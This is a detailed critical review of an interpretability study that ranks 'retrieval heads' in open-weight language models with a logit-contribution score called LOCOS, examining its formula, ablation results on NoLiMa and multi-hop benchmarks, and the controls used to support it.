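In July 2026, Gema and colleagues published an experiment comparing LOCOS with the token-matching score on NoLiMa. They used each method to rank the heads of six models, disabled the top heads in each ranking, and checked how many questions the models could still answer.

### How LOCOS scores a head

LOCOS uses φ_j, the estimate of how much a head's output from position j directly raises the logit of the answer token. The calculation for each head is as follows.

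1. At each step of the answer, compute φ_j for every position in the text.
2. Add up φ_j over the needle. Then subtract the total for the rest of the text, scaled down to the needle's length. If the needle has m tokens and the whole text has N, this gives

Φ = Σ_{j in needle} φ_j − m/(N − m) · Σ_{j outside needle} φ_j

3. Average Φ over all the answer steps in all the trials that the model answered correctly.

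A trial counts as correct if more than half of the words in the reference answer appear in the model's answer, so when the reference is a single name, that name has to appear. Gema and colleagues took this filter from Wu and colleagues. Without it, helping the model write the wrong name could raise a head's score.

For step 1, the software multiplies the answer token's vector u by the transpose of W_O once per head and step, which gives a short vector p. It then computes φ_j = α_j · (v_j · p) for each value vector v_j. This gives the same result as mapping thousands of value vectors through W_O, but takes less computation. One ordinary run of the model per trial is enough, as long as the software keeps the attention weights and value vectors.

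#### A worked example

Gema and colleagues illustrate the method with a head in layer 16 of Qwen3-8B. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to show typical sizes, and don't come from a real trial. The text has 3,000 tokens, and the 12-token needle mentions Kiasma, a museum in Helsinki. The model is about to write "Yuki". The head gives "Kiasma" 0.08 of its attention and contributes 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki" from there. The totals are:

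| | Needle | Rest of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 12 | 2,988 |
| Total contribution to "Yuki" | 4.7 | 58.3 |
| Average per token | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Total scaled to 12 tokens | 4.7 | 0.23 |

So the head's score at this step is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47.

In this example, more than 90% of the head's total effect on "Yuki" comes from outside the needle. The head still scores well because the average needle token contributes about 20 times as much as the average token elsewhere. LOCOS therefore measures the size of a head's contribution and how concentrated it is in the needle, but not what share of the head's effect comes from the needle.

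The example continues with 200 trials, which contain 247 answer steps in total. The head's score averages 3.8 and is positive in 188 of the trials. To estimate the uncertainty, Gema and colleagues resample the trials 1,000 times and recompute the average each time, which in the example gives a 95% interval of 3.1 to 4.5. They contrast this head with one that we couldn't distinguish from a head with no effect, because it averages 0.2, has an interval of −0.1 to 0.5 and is positive in 53% of trials.

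In each of the six real models, most heads scored close to zero, a few had large positive scores, and at least 50 had negative ones. Gema and colleagues interpret a negative score as a sign that the head's contribution to the answer comes mainly from outside the needle. A head can also get a negative score by reading the name in the needle and lowering its logit, as a copy suppressor does. LOCOS puts both kinds of head at the bottom of the list.

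#### Weak points in the formula

The subtraction in step 2 has little effect on the score in the worked example, where the rest of the text would have to contribute about 1,170 to cancel the needle's 4.7. In a text of 30,000 tokens, the same contribution of 58.3 would reduce the score by only 0.02. So the longer the text, the closer LOCOS comes to a plain sum of φ over the needle.

Gema and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that distracting material related to the answer would increase the second term and lower the scores of heads that match meanings broadly. But if a second sentence contributed as much to "Yuki" as the needle does, the second term would grow by only 0.02. Distractors would have to fill much of the text to lower scores substantially through this term, although even one could lower the score by drawing attention away from the needle.

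They also argue that comparing places in the text is better than comparing moments in the answer, because a head that attends to the needle all the time would score zero if its attention at non-answer steps were subtracted from its attention at answer steps. That's correct, but it isn't much of an advantage over the existing detectors. Token matching and the five attention-based rules that followed it don't subtract attention at non-answer steps, and CoRe already compares relevant text with irrelevant text.

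A more serious problem is that φ measures the push toward the right answer but ignores any push toward wrong ones. Gema and colleagues justify φ by working out how the model's loss, its penalty for giving the right token too little probability, changes with a head's output. If the right token has probability p, the gradient is

−(1 − p) · u + Σ p_v · u_v

where the sum covers every other token v, with probability p_v and unembedding vector u_v. They call the first term dominant and keep only that. But the probabilities in the second term also add up to 1 − p. If they are spread over thousands of unrelated tokens, the vectors may largely cancel out. If the model is torn between "Yuki" and one other name, the two terms are equally important.

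A head that reads the needle and raises every name by 1.3 would therefore get full credit from LOCOS, even though it doesn't help the model choose between names. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their study of name movers by measuring the gap between the right name and the wrong one.

### The models and the trials

Gema and colleagues tested Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 at 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 at 32 billion. All six are open-weight models from 2025 and much smaller than the strongest models now in use. The questions were in English and came from the one-hop part of NoLiMa.

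The test used ten context lengths from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, ten needle positions for each length, and three character names for each entry. These context lengths are short for a study of long contexts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) gives a context length of 128,000 tokens for all three Qwen models in the experiment.

They disabled the top 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 heads on each list and tested the model on 800 trials that they hadn't used for the ranking. At every position in the text, they replaced each disabled head's query with its average, so the ablation also affects heads that act before the answer begins.

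Many of the 800 test trials were probably new versions of questions used for detection. NoLiMa has only 58 combinations of needle and question, including the two-hop ones, and each one-hop entry in this design has 300 versions that differ only in name, length and position. The test shows that the heads matter across names, lengths and positions, but it's weaker evidence that they matter for new kinds of question.

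Disabling 50 heads also removes a different share of each model's heads. Qwen lists 36 layers of 32 heads for the 8B model, 40 layers of 40 for the 14B and 64 layers of 64 for the 32B, so the shares are 4.3%, 3.1% and 1.2%.

There were three main baselines. One was a random selection of heads. The other two were token-matching lists, one computed on the ordinary needle test and the other on NoLiMa itself. The second list makes the comparison fairer. LOCOS ranked its heads on NoLiMa trials, so if the only rival had been a list from the ordinary needle test, any advantage could have come from the questions instead of the formula. (They also ran an attention-only version of LOCOS, which bears on why token matching fails.)

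### The drop from 0.97 to 0.03

The highest token-matching score for any head was 0.97 on the ordinary needle test and 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues attribute the difference to NoLiMa's non-literal questions, for which the needle token a head attends to rarely matches the token the model generates.

That can't be the whole explanation, because every needle in *NOLIMA* contains the answer word for word. If a head attended mostly to the name in the needle while the model wrote that name, its token-matching score would rise, however indirect the question was. The score of 0.03 therefore suggests that hardly any head did this consistently.

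The heads may have read a copy of the name from another word, such as "Kiasma". The name may also have split into different tokens, or a default position may have had the largest attention weight. In each case the token-matching rule fails, but a sum of attention over the needle could still detect the head. So the low score is good evidence against token matching, but it doesn't show that a detector has to measure output.

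Short answers also lower the maximum possible score, which accounts for part of the drop. If Gema and colleagues divided by the length of the needle, as Wu and colleagues did, a score of 0.03 is between 7% and 18% of the maximum for answers as short as NoLiMa's. That is still far below 97%, but the drop is smaller than in the raw scores.

When the best head scores only 0.03, the order of the heads below it depends on small differences and is more affected by chance. So although the NoLiMa list is the fairer baseline in principle, it may rank the heads poorly. The list from the ordinary needle test should be more stable because its top scores are much higher, but it comes from a different task.

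### Disabling the heads

The results for Qwen3-8B are the clearest. NoLiMa's answers are single names, so a ROUGE-L score is effectively the share of trials in which the model gave the right name. The last column converts the scores into numbers of trials on that assumption.

| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L | Approximate number correct out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.401 | 321 |
| Top 5 by token matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 342 |
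| Top 50 on the less damaging token-matching list | 0.337 | 270 |
| Top 50 on the more damaging token-matching list | 0.292 | 234 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 | 0 |

The model got no names right with the top 50 LOCOS heads disabled. It kept about 73% of its original score when the top 50 heads from one token-matching list were disabled instead, and about 84% with the other list.

Both token-matching lists still seem to contain some heads that matter for NoLiMa, since the drops of 0.109 and 0.064 are probably too large to be chance. If we treat the trials as independent, a score near 0.4 on 800 trials has a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. The trials share needles, however, so the true margin is wider.

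The increase to 0.428 after disabling five heads is about 21 trials out of 800, which is within the margin of error, so it does not show that removing the supposed retrieval heads improved retrieval. The more cautious conclusion is that these five heads made no measurable contribution to the model's answers. This still counts against the detector, because it ranks them as the most important.

The pattern in Qwen3-8B held across all six models. The score always collapsed with fewer LOCOS heads disabled than token-matching heads, and in five of the six models, disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero. The models come from three families, so a quirk of one architecture is unlikely to explain LOCOS's advantage over token matching.

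LOCOS may have missed some of the heads involved even when the score is zero. If several heads have to work in sequence, disabling any one stage is enough to lose the answer. The model may connect Dresden with the Semper Opera House in earlier heads or MLPs, and the LOCOS heads may only raise the name's logit at the end. Since φ measures a head's direct effect on the answer's logit, it favours heads that perform this last step. These could still be ordinary copying heads that read the name from wherever earlier layers have put it.

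The paper's title calls these heads "non-literal retrieval heads". The experiment shows that they are necessary for answering non-literal questions, but not that they do the non-literal part of the task.

### Factual recall and arithmetic

A model may score zero on NoLiMa because it can't retrieve the name, or because it can't do anything. LOCOS makes the second possibility a real concern, since it selects heads that strongly affect the output. To check, Gema and colleagues disabled the same heads and gave the models tasks that don't require searching a text:

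- questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions that the model has to answer from memory
- associations between cities and countries, which they wrote themselves
- addition and subtraction of two numbers

Performance stayed close to its original level on recall and arithmetic, so the collapse on NoLiMa wasn't a general breakdown. The recall results also partly address the worry that LOCOS selects heads that promote names of every kind, because a model without such heads might also do worse at recalling the names of countries.

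Arithmetic is arguably the more informative control, though it looks less related. To add two numbers, the model has to move information about both from the prompt to the position where it writes the answer. It was still able to do this without the LOCOS heads, so some movement of information between positions doesn't need them, at least over short distances.

But these two-number sums are much easier than the school word problems on which the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' masked model fell sharply. The sums have no story to reread and no intermediate results to carry forward, so the arithmetic control doesn't test whether a model without its LOCOS heads could still reason through a longer problem.

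Disabling 50 random heads changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy by no more than 0.05 on two other long-text benchmarks, which test multi-step questions. Losing 50 heads is therefore not enough by itself to break the model's long-text abilities, and the effect depends on which heads are disabled.

Gema and colleagues combine the retrieval and recall results in a "dissociation score", which is high when retrieval gets worse while recall stays intact. LOCOS had the highest peak score in every model. But if disabling the token-matching heads also leaves recall intact, this result mostly repeats the finding that disabling the LOCOS heads does more damage on NoLiMa.

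### The same heads on the ordinary needle test

If LOCOS finds the heads that write the answer, some of them should also matter for literal retrieval. Gema and colleagues disabled the heads that LOCOS had selected on NoLiMa and ran the ordinary needle test. Scores fell in five of the six models. In every model, disabling the heads hurt needle-test scores less than NoLiMa scores, and the gap grew as more heads were disabled.

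They conclude that the list contains two kinds of heads. Some write toward the answer in both tasks, and disabling them hurts performance on both. Others write toward the answer only when the question is non-literal, which would explain the larger drop on NoLiMa. They present this second group as what LOCOS adds to attention-based scoring.

The results fit this account, but there are simpler reasons to expect the same pattern. The heads were selected on NoLiMa, so they ought to matter most there. NoLiMa is also a harder test, and a model that can barely do a task may fail after damage that would still let it do an easier one.

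The scoring also widens the gap. A damaged model that recalls only part of the sentence gets partial credit on the ordinary needle test, while one that misses the name on NoLiMa gets none. The same damage to retrieval might therefore produce a gradual decline on the needle test and a steep one on NoLiMa.

A better test would compare both lists on both tasks. If the token-matching heads mattered more for literal questions and the LOCOS heads mattered more for non-literal ones, NoLiMa's difficulty couldn't explain both results. But Gema and colleagues disabled only the LOCOS heads in their comparison.

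They also didn't run LOCOS on the ordinary needle test. Their theory predicts that LOCOS and token matching should rank heads in much the same order on literal questions, but this remains untested. They describe their results as consistent with the prediction, citing the drop from 0.97 to 0.03 and the ablation results on NoLiMa, but neither compares the two rankings on literal questions.

### The detectors left out

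Gema and colleagues write in their abstract that LOCOS makes retrieval collapse at lower head counts than "every attention-based baseline". However, the only published attention-based detector they ran was token matching, not HeadKV, CompressKV or QRHead. The paper's proofs cover HeadKV and CompressKV, but proving that a score can't distinguish two hypothetical heads doesn't show how well it ranks the heads in Qwen3-8B.

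This is a significant gap, because token matching is the strictest of these rules and the one most likely to fail on NoLiMa. HeadKV and CompressKV would have been easy to add, since they need only the attention weights from the answer steps, which LOCOS already records. Both could raise the score of a head that attends to the name without giving it the largest weight, but not of a head that gets the name from "Kiasma", unless the researcher labelled the whole needle as the answer.

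QRHead would have been the most interesting method to compare, because it counts attention to any part of the relevant passage, including words such as "Kiasma". Zhang and colleagues published it in June 2025, about a year before the LOCOS experiment.

*HeadMem* (November 2026) provides some indirect evidence about how such a detector would do on NoLiMa. Its method uses 80 questions from a different benchmark to select 16 heads by how much attention goes from the question's words to the answer, a rule close to QRHead's. For each new question, it uses those heads' attention to pick 2,048 tokens of the text, and the model rereads only those tokens before answering.

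On NoLiMa texts of 8,000 tokens, this method scored 24.2 points higher than BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Its score was statistically indistinguishable from the score when the model read the whole text. So heads chosen only by their attention on other questions can help locate a needle that shares no words with the question.

This result is less impressive than it sounds. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and NoLiMa's questions share almost none with the needle. Also, 2,048 tokens is about a quarter of an 8,000-token text, so a random selection of that size would contain the needle fairly often. The method uses the heads only to find the passage and relies on the rest of the model to produce the name, so we can't infer that disabling these heads would reduce the NoLiMa score to zero. But the result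 suggests that QRHead would have been a harder baseline to beat than token matching.

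## Whether ignoring outputs explains the failure

LOCOS does well on NoLiMa, where token matching does badly, but measuring outputs is only one of the differences between them. LOCOS also drops the token match, counts the whole needle instead of a single position, and subtracts what the head does elsewhere in the text. Gema and colleagues ran a control that separates the effect of measuring outputs from the other changes. It suggests that ignoring outputs accounts for about half of token matching's failure on Qwen3-8B, and for little or none of it on three of the other five models.

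### The same formula without the outputs

The attention-only control keeps the LOCOS calculation but replaces φ_j with the attention weight α_j. At each step of the answer, a head's score is its attention to the needle minus its attention to the rest of the text, scaled down to the needle's length.

This turns out to be simpler than it looks. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head that gives the needle a share M gives everything else 1 − M. With a needle of m tokens in a text of N, the score is

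M − m/(N − m) · (1 − M) = (N·M − m)/(N − m)

Since N and m are the same for every head, the score at any one step ranks the heads by M. In a text of 3,000 tokens with a 12-token needle, a head with M = 0.30 scores 0.297 and a head with M = 0.20 scores 0.197. Averaging over texts of different lengths could reorder only heads that are nearly tied. The subtraction therefore has almost no effect, and the control is in effect a plain sum of attention over the needle, which makes it a fair stand-in for the attention-sum detectors that Gema and colleagues left out of their comparison.

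They disabled the heads that each method ranked highest and scored the models on NoLiMa, where a lower score means more damage:

| Model | Heads disabled | Attention-only control | LOCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.148 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.346 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.118 | 0.369 |

LOCOS also did more damage on Gemma-3-12B, and the two methods were about level on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Measuring outputs therefore clearly helped on three of the six models, made little difference on two and hurt on one, which falls short of the improvement "on most models" that Gema and colleagues report.

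For Qwen3-8B, the token-matching list computed on NoLiMa left a score of 0.337, the control left 0.148, and LOCOS left 0.000. Replacing token matching with a sum of attention therefore accounts for 0.189, or 56%, of LOCOS's gain over token matching, and adding outputs accounts for the other 44%. With the token-matching list computed on the ordinary needle test, which left 0.292, the split is almost even.

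These shares are rough because the score can't fall below zero, which may hide some of LOCOS's advantage, and because the effects of disabling heads don't simply add up when some heads can compensate for others. But token matching was a very weak starting point. Disabling random heads in Qwen3-8B left scores between 0.358 and 0.402, so the token-matching list from NoLiMa did only slightly more damage than a random list, while a detector with no information about outputs did far better.

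The control also contradicts the claim in Gema and colleagues' conference abstract that LOCOS beats every attention-based baseline, because the control did more damage than LOCOS on Gemma-3-27B with 20 heads disabled. The full paper's abstract refers instead to "prior attention-based detections", which fits the results for token matching.

Even the gain from measuring outputs may come partly from the length of the heads' output vectors rather than their direction. φ depends on both, and the control ignores both. Suppose a head gives the needle a lot of attention but adds only a tiny vector to the residual stream. The control would rank it highly. LOCOS wouldn't, but neither would any score that took the vector's length into account, such as the one Kobayashi and colleagues proposed. Running the same formula with that length in place of φ would show how much the direction matters, but Gema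 and colleagues don't report such a test.

The LOCOS paper itself concludes that considering outputs mainly makes detection more reliable. Disabling the 50 heads selected by LOCOS left no model with a score much above 0.1, while disabling the 50 selected by the control left Qwen3-32B with 0.346. That is a good reason to choose LOCOS for a model on which nobody has compared the two, but greater reliability is a weaker claim than that attention can't find these heads.

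### The name is already in the needle

Gema and colleagues say that heads transform what they read, for example from "Kiasma", a museum, to "Yuki", the person who lives beside it. But every NoLiMa needle contains the name, so an ordinary copying head could fetch it. Their trials also rule out the most literal version of this explanation, because they ran each NoLiMa entry with three different names. A head's value and output matrices don't change between trials, so if it writes "Yuki" from "Kiasma" in one trial and a different name in the next, the state at "Kiasma" must already have differed. The simplest explanation is that an earlier head had copied the name there. The head that LOCOS detects may have to convert the name from one internal form to another, but it can't derive the name from the museum alone.

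The non-literal part of NoLiMa is the link between the question and the needle, which affects where the model's heads attend. We should therefore expect attention to reveal a good deal about retrieval on this benchmark, and the control suggests that it does. Performance would depend more on what the heads write in a benchmark whose answers reworded the needle.

Splitting each head's LOCOS score between the name and the other words in the needle could show how much of the retrieval on NoLiMa is copying. The researchers could easily report this split, because LOCOS computes φ_j for every token before adding the values up. In their illustrative example, "Kiasma" supplies 1.3 of the needle's 4.7, but they don't say which tokens supply the other 3.4, and they give no breakdown for real trials.

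The other test would vary the word order. The state at "Kiasma" can contain the name in "Yuki lives next to Kiasma" but not in "Kiasma is next to where Yuki lives", because each position has access only to the text before it. If token matching fails mainly because heads pick up the name from the landmark, token matching should do better on the second kind of sentence.

#### What a score of 0.03 means

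Gema and colleagues write that the scoring criterion causes the drop from 0.97 to 0.03, not a difference in how the model retrieves. They mean the requirement that tokens match, but short answers also lower the score, by an amount that depends on the denominator. Wu and colleagues use the length of the needle. Gema and colleagues state when a head gets credit on NoLiMa but not what they divide by, and the notes to Wu et al.'s code, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces them, don't give the formula either. Three denominators are plausible, and each gives 0.03 a different meaning:

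| Denominator | Tokens copied per trial | Share of a 2-to-5-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| The needle, 12 tokens | 0.36 | 7% to 18% |
| The answer, 2 to 5 tokens | 0.06 to 0.15 | 3% |
| Everything the model writes, say 10 tokens | 0.30 | 6% to 15% |

In all three cases, the best head copies less than a fifth of the answer by Wu et al.'s rule, so short answers exaggerate the drop but are not its only cause. With the original denominator, the score falls by a factor of about 32. Short answers explain a factor of between 2.4 and 6, which leaves a factor of roughly 5 to 13 for other causes.

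The third denominator could matter more if the models wrote long answers. Gema and colleagues allowed up to 50 tokens, and at that length a score of 0.03 would mean 1.5 copied tokens per trial, or most of a two-token name. Such long answers are unlikely, since the same denominator gave 0.97 on the needle test, where the model must have stopped soon after repeating the needle.

None of this explains why disabling the token-matching heads did so little, because the ablation experiment depends only on how the heads rank.

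### Whether the ablation result is circular

LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit. The ablation experiment then tests whether disabling those heads makes the answer disappear. One objection is that disabling *any* heads that raise the answer's logit would have this effect, whether or not they retrieve anything.

Gema and colleagues respond by disabling the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they interpret as a sign of a strong push toward the answer from outside the needle. If the sceptic were right, disabling these heads should also prevent the models from answering correctly. But NoLiMa scores stayed close to normal in all six models, about where they were with random heads disabled, and factual recall and arithmetic were unaffected.

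The result is clear, but the bottom of the list is a poor place to look for heads that push toward the answer. LOCOS multiplies contributions from outside the needle by m/(N − m), which is about 0.004 for a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text. To score −1, a head that contributes nothing from the needle would have to add 249 to the answer's logit from the rest of the text, while a head that reads the needle would only have to lower the answer's logit by 1.

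The bottom 50 probably include many heads of the second kind. Disabling such heads should leave retrieval unchanged or even improve it, so this outcome is not evidence against the sceptic's view.

They also state that the bottom heads contribute as much to the logit, in absolute terms, as the top heads. But their plots show a lopsided distribution of scores, with a few large positive values, and they don't report the raw contributions from outside the needle. A more direct control would rank heads by those raw contributions, exclude any on the LOCOS list, and disable the top 50 that remain.

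The attention-only control is better evidence against the sceptic's objection. It doesn't use the direction of the answer, yet it found heads that mattered on several models. If the experiment just favoured whichever list contained the heads that pushed hardest toward the answer, the control should not have beaten LOCOS on Gemma-3-27B.

### What later layers do to a head's output

LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the logits and leaves out what later heads and MLPs do with its output. This omission matters most for heads in early layers, which have more of the network after them, so LOCOS may score late heads higher simply because of their position. In the three Qwen3 models, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads (those that share keys and values) all lie near the end, in layers 29 to 34 of 36, 30 to 38 of 40, and 54 to 62 of 64. But in OLMo-3.1-32B they range from layer 27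 to layer 57 of 64, and in Gemma-3-12B they are spread across the whole model.

#### The tuned lens

To test for this bias, Gema and colleagues used a tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from its state after a given layer. For each layer, the lens has a matrix A and a constant vector, fitted so that the predicted probabilities of the next token are as close as possible to the model's real ones. The corrected contribution is

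φ_j = uᵀ A o_j + constant

where o_j is the head's output from position j and u is the answer token's row of the unembedding matrix. The matrix estimates what usually becomes of such an output by the end of the network. The constant is the same at every position, so it disappears when LOCOS subtracts the rest of the text from the needle.

They applied the lens to Gemma-3-27B, the model on which attention had beaten LOCOS. The high-scoring heads stayed in roughly the same layers, 35 to 60 of 62, so the direct projection alone doesn't explain why late heads score highly. Two heads in layer 11 also appeared among the top heads for the first time.

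Correcting the LOCOS score only partly closed its gap with the attention score, so the direct projection does not seem to fully explain the reversal. With many heads disabled, the lens correction removed much of the gap. With few heads disabled, however, disabling heads from the uncorrected LOCOS list did more damage than disabling heads from either the corrected list or the attention-only list. LOCOS seems to have put a few important heads at the very top and then ranked the next ones badly.

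Gema and colleagues conclude that, in this model, attention carries "more causal signal than any linear write-projection we evaluate". They don't know why. Gemma-3-12B shows the opposite pattern, so the cause can't simply be something all Gemma models share.

The lens is also a limited correction. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that it can't capture what MLPs do, because MLPs aren't linear, but they believe it can account for later attention heads. That holds only while the later heads' attention stays fixed. A head can also change where later heads attend, as four heads in GPT-2 Small did when they shifted the name movers' attention away from the wrong name. This effect passes through a softmax, so a single matrix can't represent it. The matrix is also an average over ordinary text, in which few passages require the model to find a needle.

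#### Activation patching

Patching avoids these approximations because the later layers run as usual. Gema and colleagues used it on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Because it compares the answer's logit with the strongest competitor's, it also corrects for heads that raise the logits of every name at once, which LOCOS does not do.

Most of the top ten heads that patching identified were in the upper layers of both models, broadly matching LOCOS. But the two methods' top-ten lists shared only 2 heads on Qwen3-8B and 3 on Gemma-3-12B.

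That overlap is more than chance would produce. Two random sets of ten from Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would share about 0.09 heads on average, and perhaps half a head if both sets came from the last seven layers. But the agreement between the score and the effect it is supposed to predict is still low. The missing heads might rank just below the top ten, within the LOCOS top 50, but Gema and colleagues report only the overlap of the top tens.

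Patching can also miss heads that matter. Restoring one head tests whether it can help by itself, while disabling 50 heads tests whether the model depends on something in the group. A head that works only in combination with others can look useless when restored alone, even if it looks essential when disabled with the group. Gema and colleagues therefore recommend treating the LOCOS list as a group of heads that matter together, not individually. That is reasonable, but it means a high LOCOS score is weak evidence about any particular head.

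The paper compares the patching results with LOCOS but not with the attention-only control. If measuring outputs makes a detector better at finding heads with a causal effect, the LOCOS list should share more heads with the patching list than the control's list does. LOCOS and patching share 2 or 3 heads, but without the control's overlap, we can't tell whether measuring outputs helped.

#### High contribution on every prompt

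The oddest disagreement is over layer 0, the first layer of Gemma-3-12B. LOCOS ranks several of that layer's heads in its top ten, while patching ranks none of them in its own. Gema and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The direct projection may overstate what these heads do, or the heads may belong to a circuit with backups, in which case patching them one at a time would understate their importance.

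We have some reason to favour the first explanation. The state entering layer 0 at each position contains only that position's own token, so a layer-0 head has no access to the meaning of the question or the needle. It could raise "Yuki" by reading the name itself, but it would do much the same whether or not the question was about Dresden. Its direct contribution would therefore not be evidence of retrieval, though it might still supply information that later heads use.

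Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small. Like LOCOS, their method starts with each component's direct push toward a chosen token. It then passes the credit backward to the components that fed it. They tested the method on sentences in which one name appears twice, the kind Wang and colleagues had used to find the name movers and the heads that steer them, and then on matched sentences with no repeated name.

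Heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 received credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the matched sentences. For other strong contributors, the drop was at most 19 points. Components in layer 0 received credit about as often as before. Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term, a constant that a network adds whatever its input. A component can therefore contribute a lot to an answer without doing anything specific to the task.

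Contribution can still be a useful guide. When Chen and colleagues scored how strongly each component feeds later ones in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores predicted well how much damage cutting those connections would do, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96. But they calculated these correlations within layers, while LOCOS ranks heads *across* layers, so a high-scoring head in layer 0 can displace a useful head from another layer.

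The problem showed up only with the matched sentences, and Chen and colleagues point out that some tasks have no suitable match. For needle tests, a researcher could create one by keeping the text and asking about something else, then measure the contribution to "Yuki" again and subtract it from the original measurement. LOCOS compares the needle with other parts of the same text. This removes contributions that are equal everywhere, but not those that come from the name regardless of the question.

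### An ablation that changes where heads read

Gema and colleagues disable a head by replacing its query with an average one, leaving its value and output matrices intact. This disrupts where the head attends, although the experiment is meant to show the importance of what heads output.

A head's output depends on its attention, so this is less contradictory than it sounds. In the illustrative example, the head gives "Kiasma" 0.08 of its attention, which adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". If the head spread its attention evenly over 3,000 tokens, "Kiasma" would get 0.00033 and the contribution would shrink to about 0.005. The head would still write an output, but that output would contain almost nothing from the needle.

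The collapse on NoLiMa therefore shows that the model needs at least some of these heads to direct their attention properly, but it doesn't show which part of their output matters. Flattening the attention removes the part that points toward the answer, along with everything else the head carries from the needle, including anything that later layers use. LOCOS measures only the part that points toward the answer, which the ablation doesn't test separately.

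The ablation may also leave some heads working. Each head still compares its average query with a different key at every position, and the keys depend on the text, so the new attention pattern is not "content-independent", as Gema and colleagues call it. If a head's average query happens to match names, the head will keep attending to names. They describe the software as setting the query to zero, which would avoid this problem by making the attention exactly even.

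This matters most for the token-matching lists, because the evidence against them is that disabling their heads did little harm. Some of those heads may be irrelevant to NoLiMa, but ablation with the average query may have barely changed others. But flattening attention should most affect heads that concentrated their attention on the needle, which are the heads an attention sum ranks highest. If the ablation method favours either side, it probably favours the attention-only control, which makes LOCOS's wins on three models more convincing.

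The experiments by Wu and colleagues have a similar limitation. According to the notes on Ecosyste.ms, their code masks either the head's attention matrix or, with the fast attention software, its query. If masking the query means setting it to zero, the head still outputs an average of the whole text.

A sharper test would leave each head's attention unchanged and subtract only the part of its output that points along u, the direction of the answer token. If the model could no longer name Yuki, that would mean it needs the direct push that LOCOS measures. If it still could, the heads would matter for some other reason.

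## Multi-hop questions, changing contexts and images

Most detectors find retrieval heads using tests in which a single passage holds the answer. Real questions often need several facts from different places, and sometimes the evidence is an image. A list of heads can fail on such tasks because the score did not account for what the heads write. It can also fail because the detection task was too different, because averaging obscured heads that work only occasionally, or because the score required tokens to match. The evidence from multi-hop questions, changing contexts and images points mostly to the last three causes.

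### Questions that need several facts

Gema and colleagues tested whether their heads mattered on two benchmarks they hadn't used for detection. One was MuSiQue, a multi-paragraph question set that Wu and colleagues also used. The other, BABILong, scatters a simple story through a long text and asks where something ended up. In one story, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, grabs it again and goes to the kitchen, and the model has to say where the football is. The text names many places, so the model can't find the right one by matching words. But "kitchen" appears in the text, so an ordinary copying head could write it once other heads had worked out which place to read.

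Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. The MuSiQue result is much clearer than the one Wu and colleagues got from an older Mistral model, whose initial score was too low to fall much.

The researchers compared the effects of disabling LOCOS heads, random heads and the heads on the token-matching list from the ordinary needle test, using six models and two benchmarks. Disabling LOCOS heads reduced accuracy the most in only 6 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, though it reduced accuracy by at least 0.10 in 8 of the 12. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of the 12.

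On MuSiQue, the token-matching heads mattered more than the LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, disabling the token-matching heads slightly raised accuracy in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, while disabling the LOCOS heads lowered it in every model. So in Gemma-3-27B and OLMo, the same 50 token-matching heads were more important than the LOCOS heads for one multi-hop task and apparently useless for the other. We therefore can't say whether copying tests generally find or miss the heads for multi-hop questions.

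Gema and colleagues suggest that MuSiQue needs both literal and non-literal retrieval. This fits poorly with their conclusion from the needle test that the LOCOS list already contains both kinds of head. If it does, disabling a list of copying heads shouldn't do more damage than disabling the LOCOS list.

The detection task may explain more, because the token-matching list came from tests in which the model repeats a whole sentence, and the LOCOS list from tests in which it writes one name. The lists differ in their data as well as their scores, so we can't credit either list's wins to whether its score measures outputs. The attention-only control would have separated the effect of the data from that of the score, but the researchers didn't run it on these benchmarks.

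### The right heads, but not the right answers

Developers often train a model further on artificial examples so that it can handle longer texts, because long real examples are expensive to label. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) studied whether artificial examples of multi-hop questions train the same heads as real ones.

They took two models that could handle 8,000 tokens, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, and trained their attention heads on texts of 32,000 tokens. There were three tasks:

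- MDQA, in which one paragraph answers the question
- MuSiQue, limited to questions that chain three facts
- SummHay Citation, in which the model reads ten documents and gives the numbers of the two that support a statement

Each task had several artificial versions. They differed in whether they used realistic names or four-letter codes, and in whether the text around the facts was varied or repeated the same few sentences about green grass and blue sky. In the most artificial version of MuSiQue, the texts contained only records to look up, with no ordinary language. One question was "What is the TZAM of the UDPB of the ERQG of KVTJ?" The model has to find ERQG in the record KVTJ, which leads to the record FQDR. UDPB in FQDR leads to BPUG, and TZAM in BPUG gives the answer, XDPW.

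The retrieval score was based on token matches with the answer, divided by the answer's length so that short answers didn't cap the score. Any head scoring above zero counted as a retrieval head. But a head gets no credit for finding an intermediate string such as FQDR or BPUG, because only the final answer counts. This is a serious omission for multi-hop questions, and it comes from the choice of target, not from using attention.

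The table gives the results for Llama on MuSiQue. The third column follows from the overlap rates that the researchers report.

| Training data | Retrieval heads | Also found with real data | F1 on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 129 | 129 | 0.45 |
| Realistic names, repeated filler | 112 | 85 | 0.41 |
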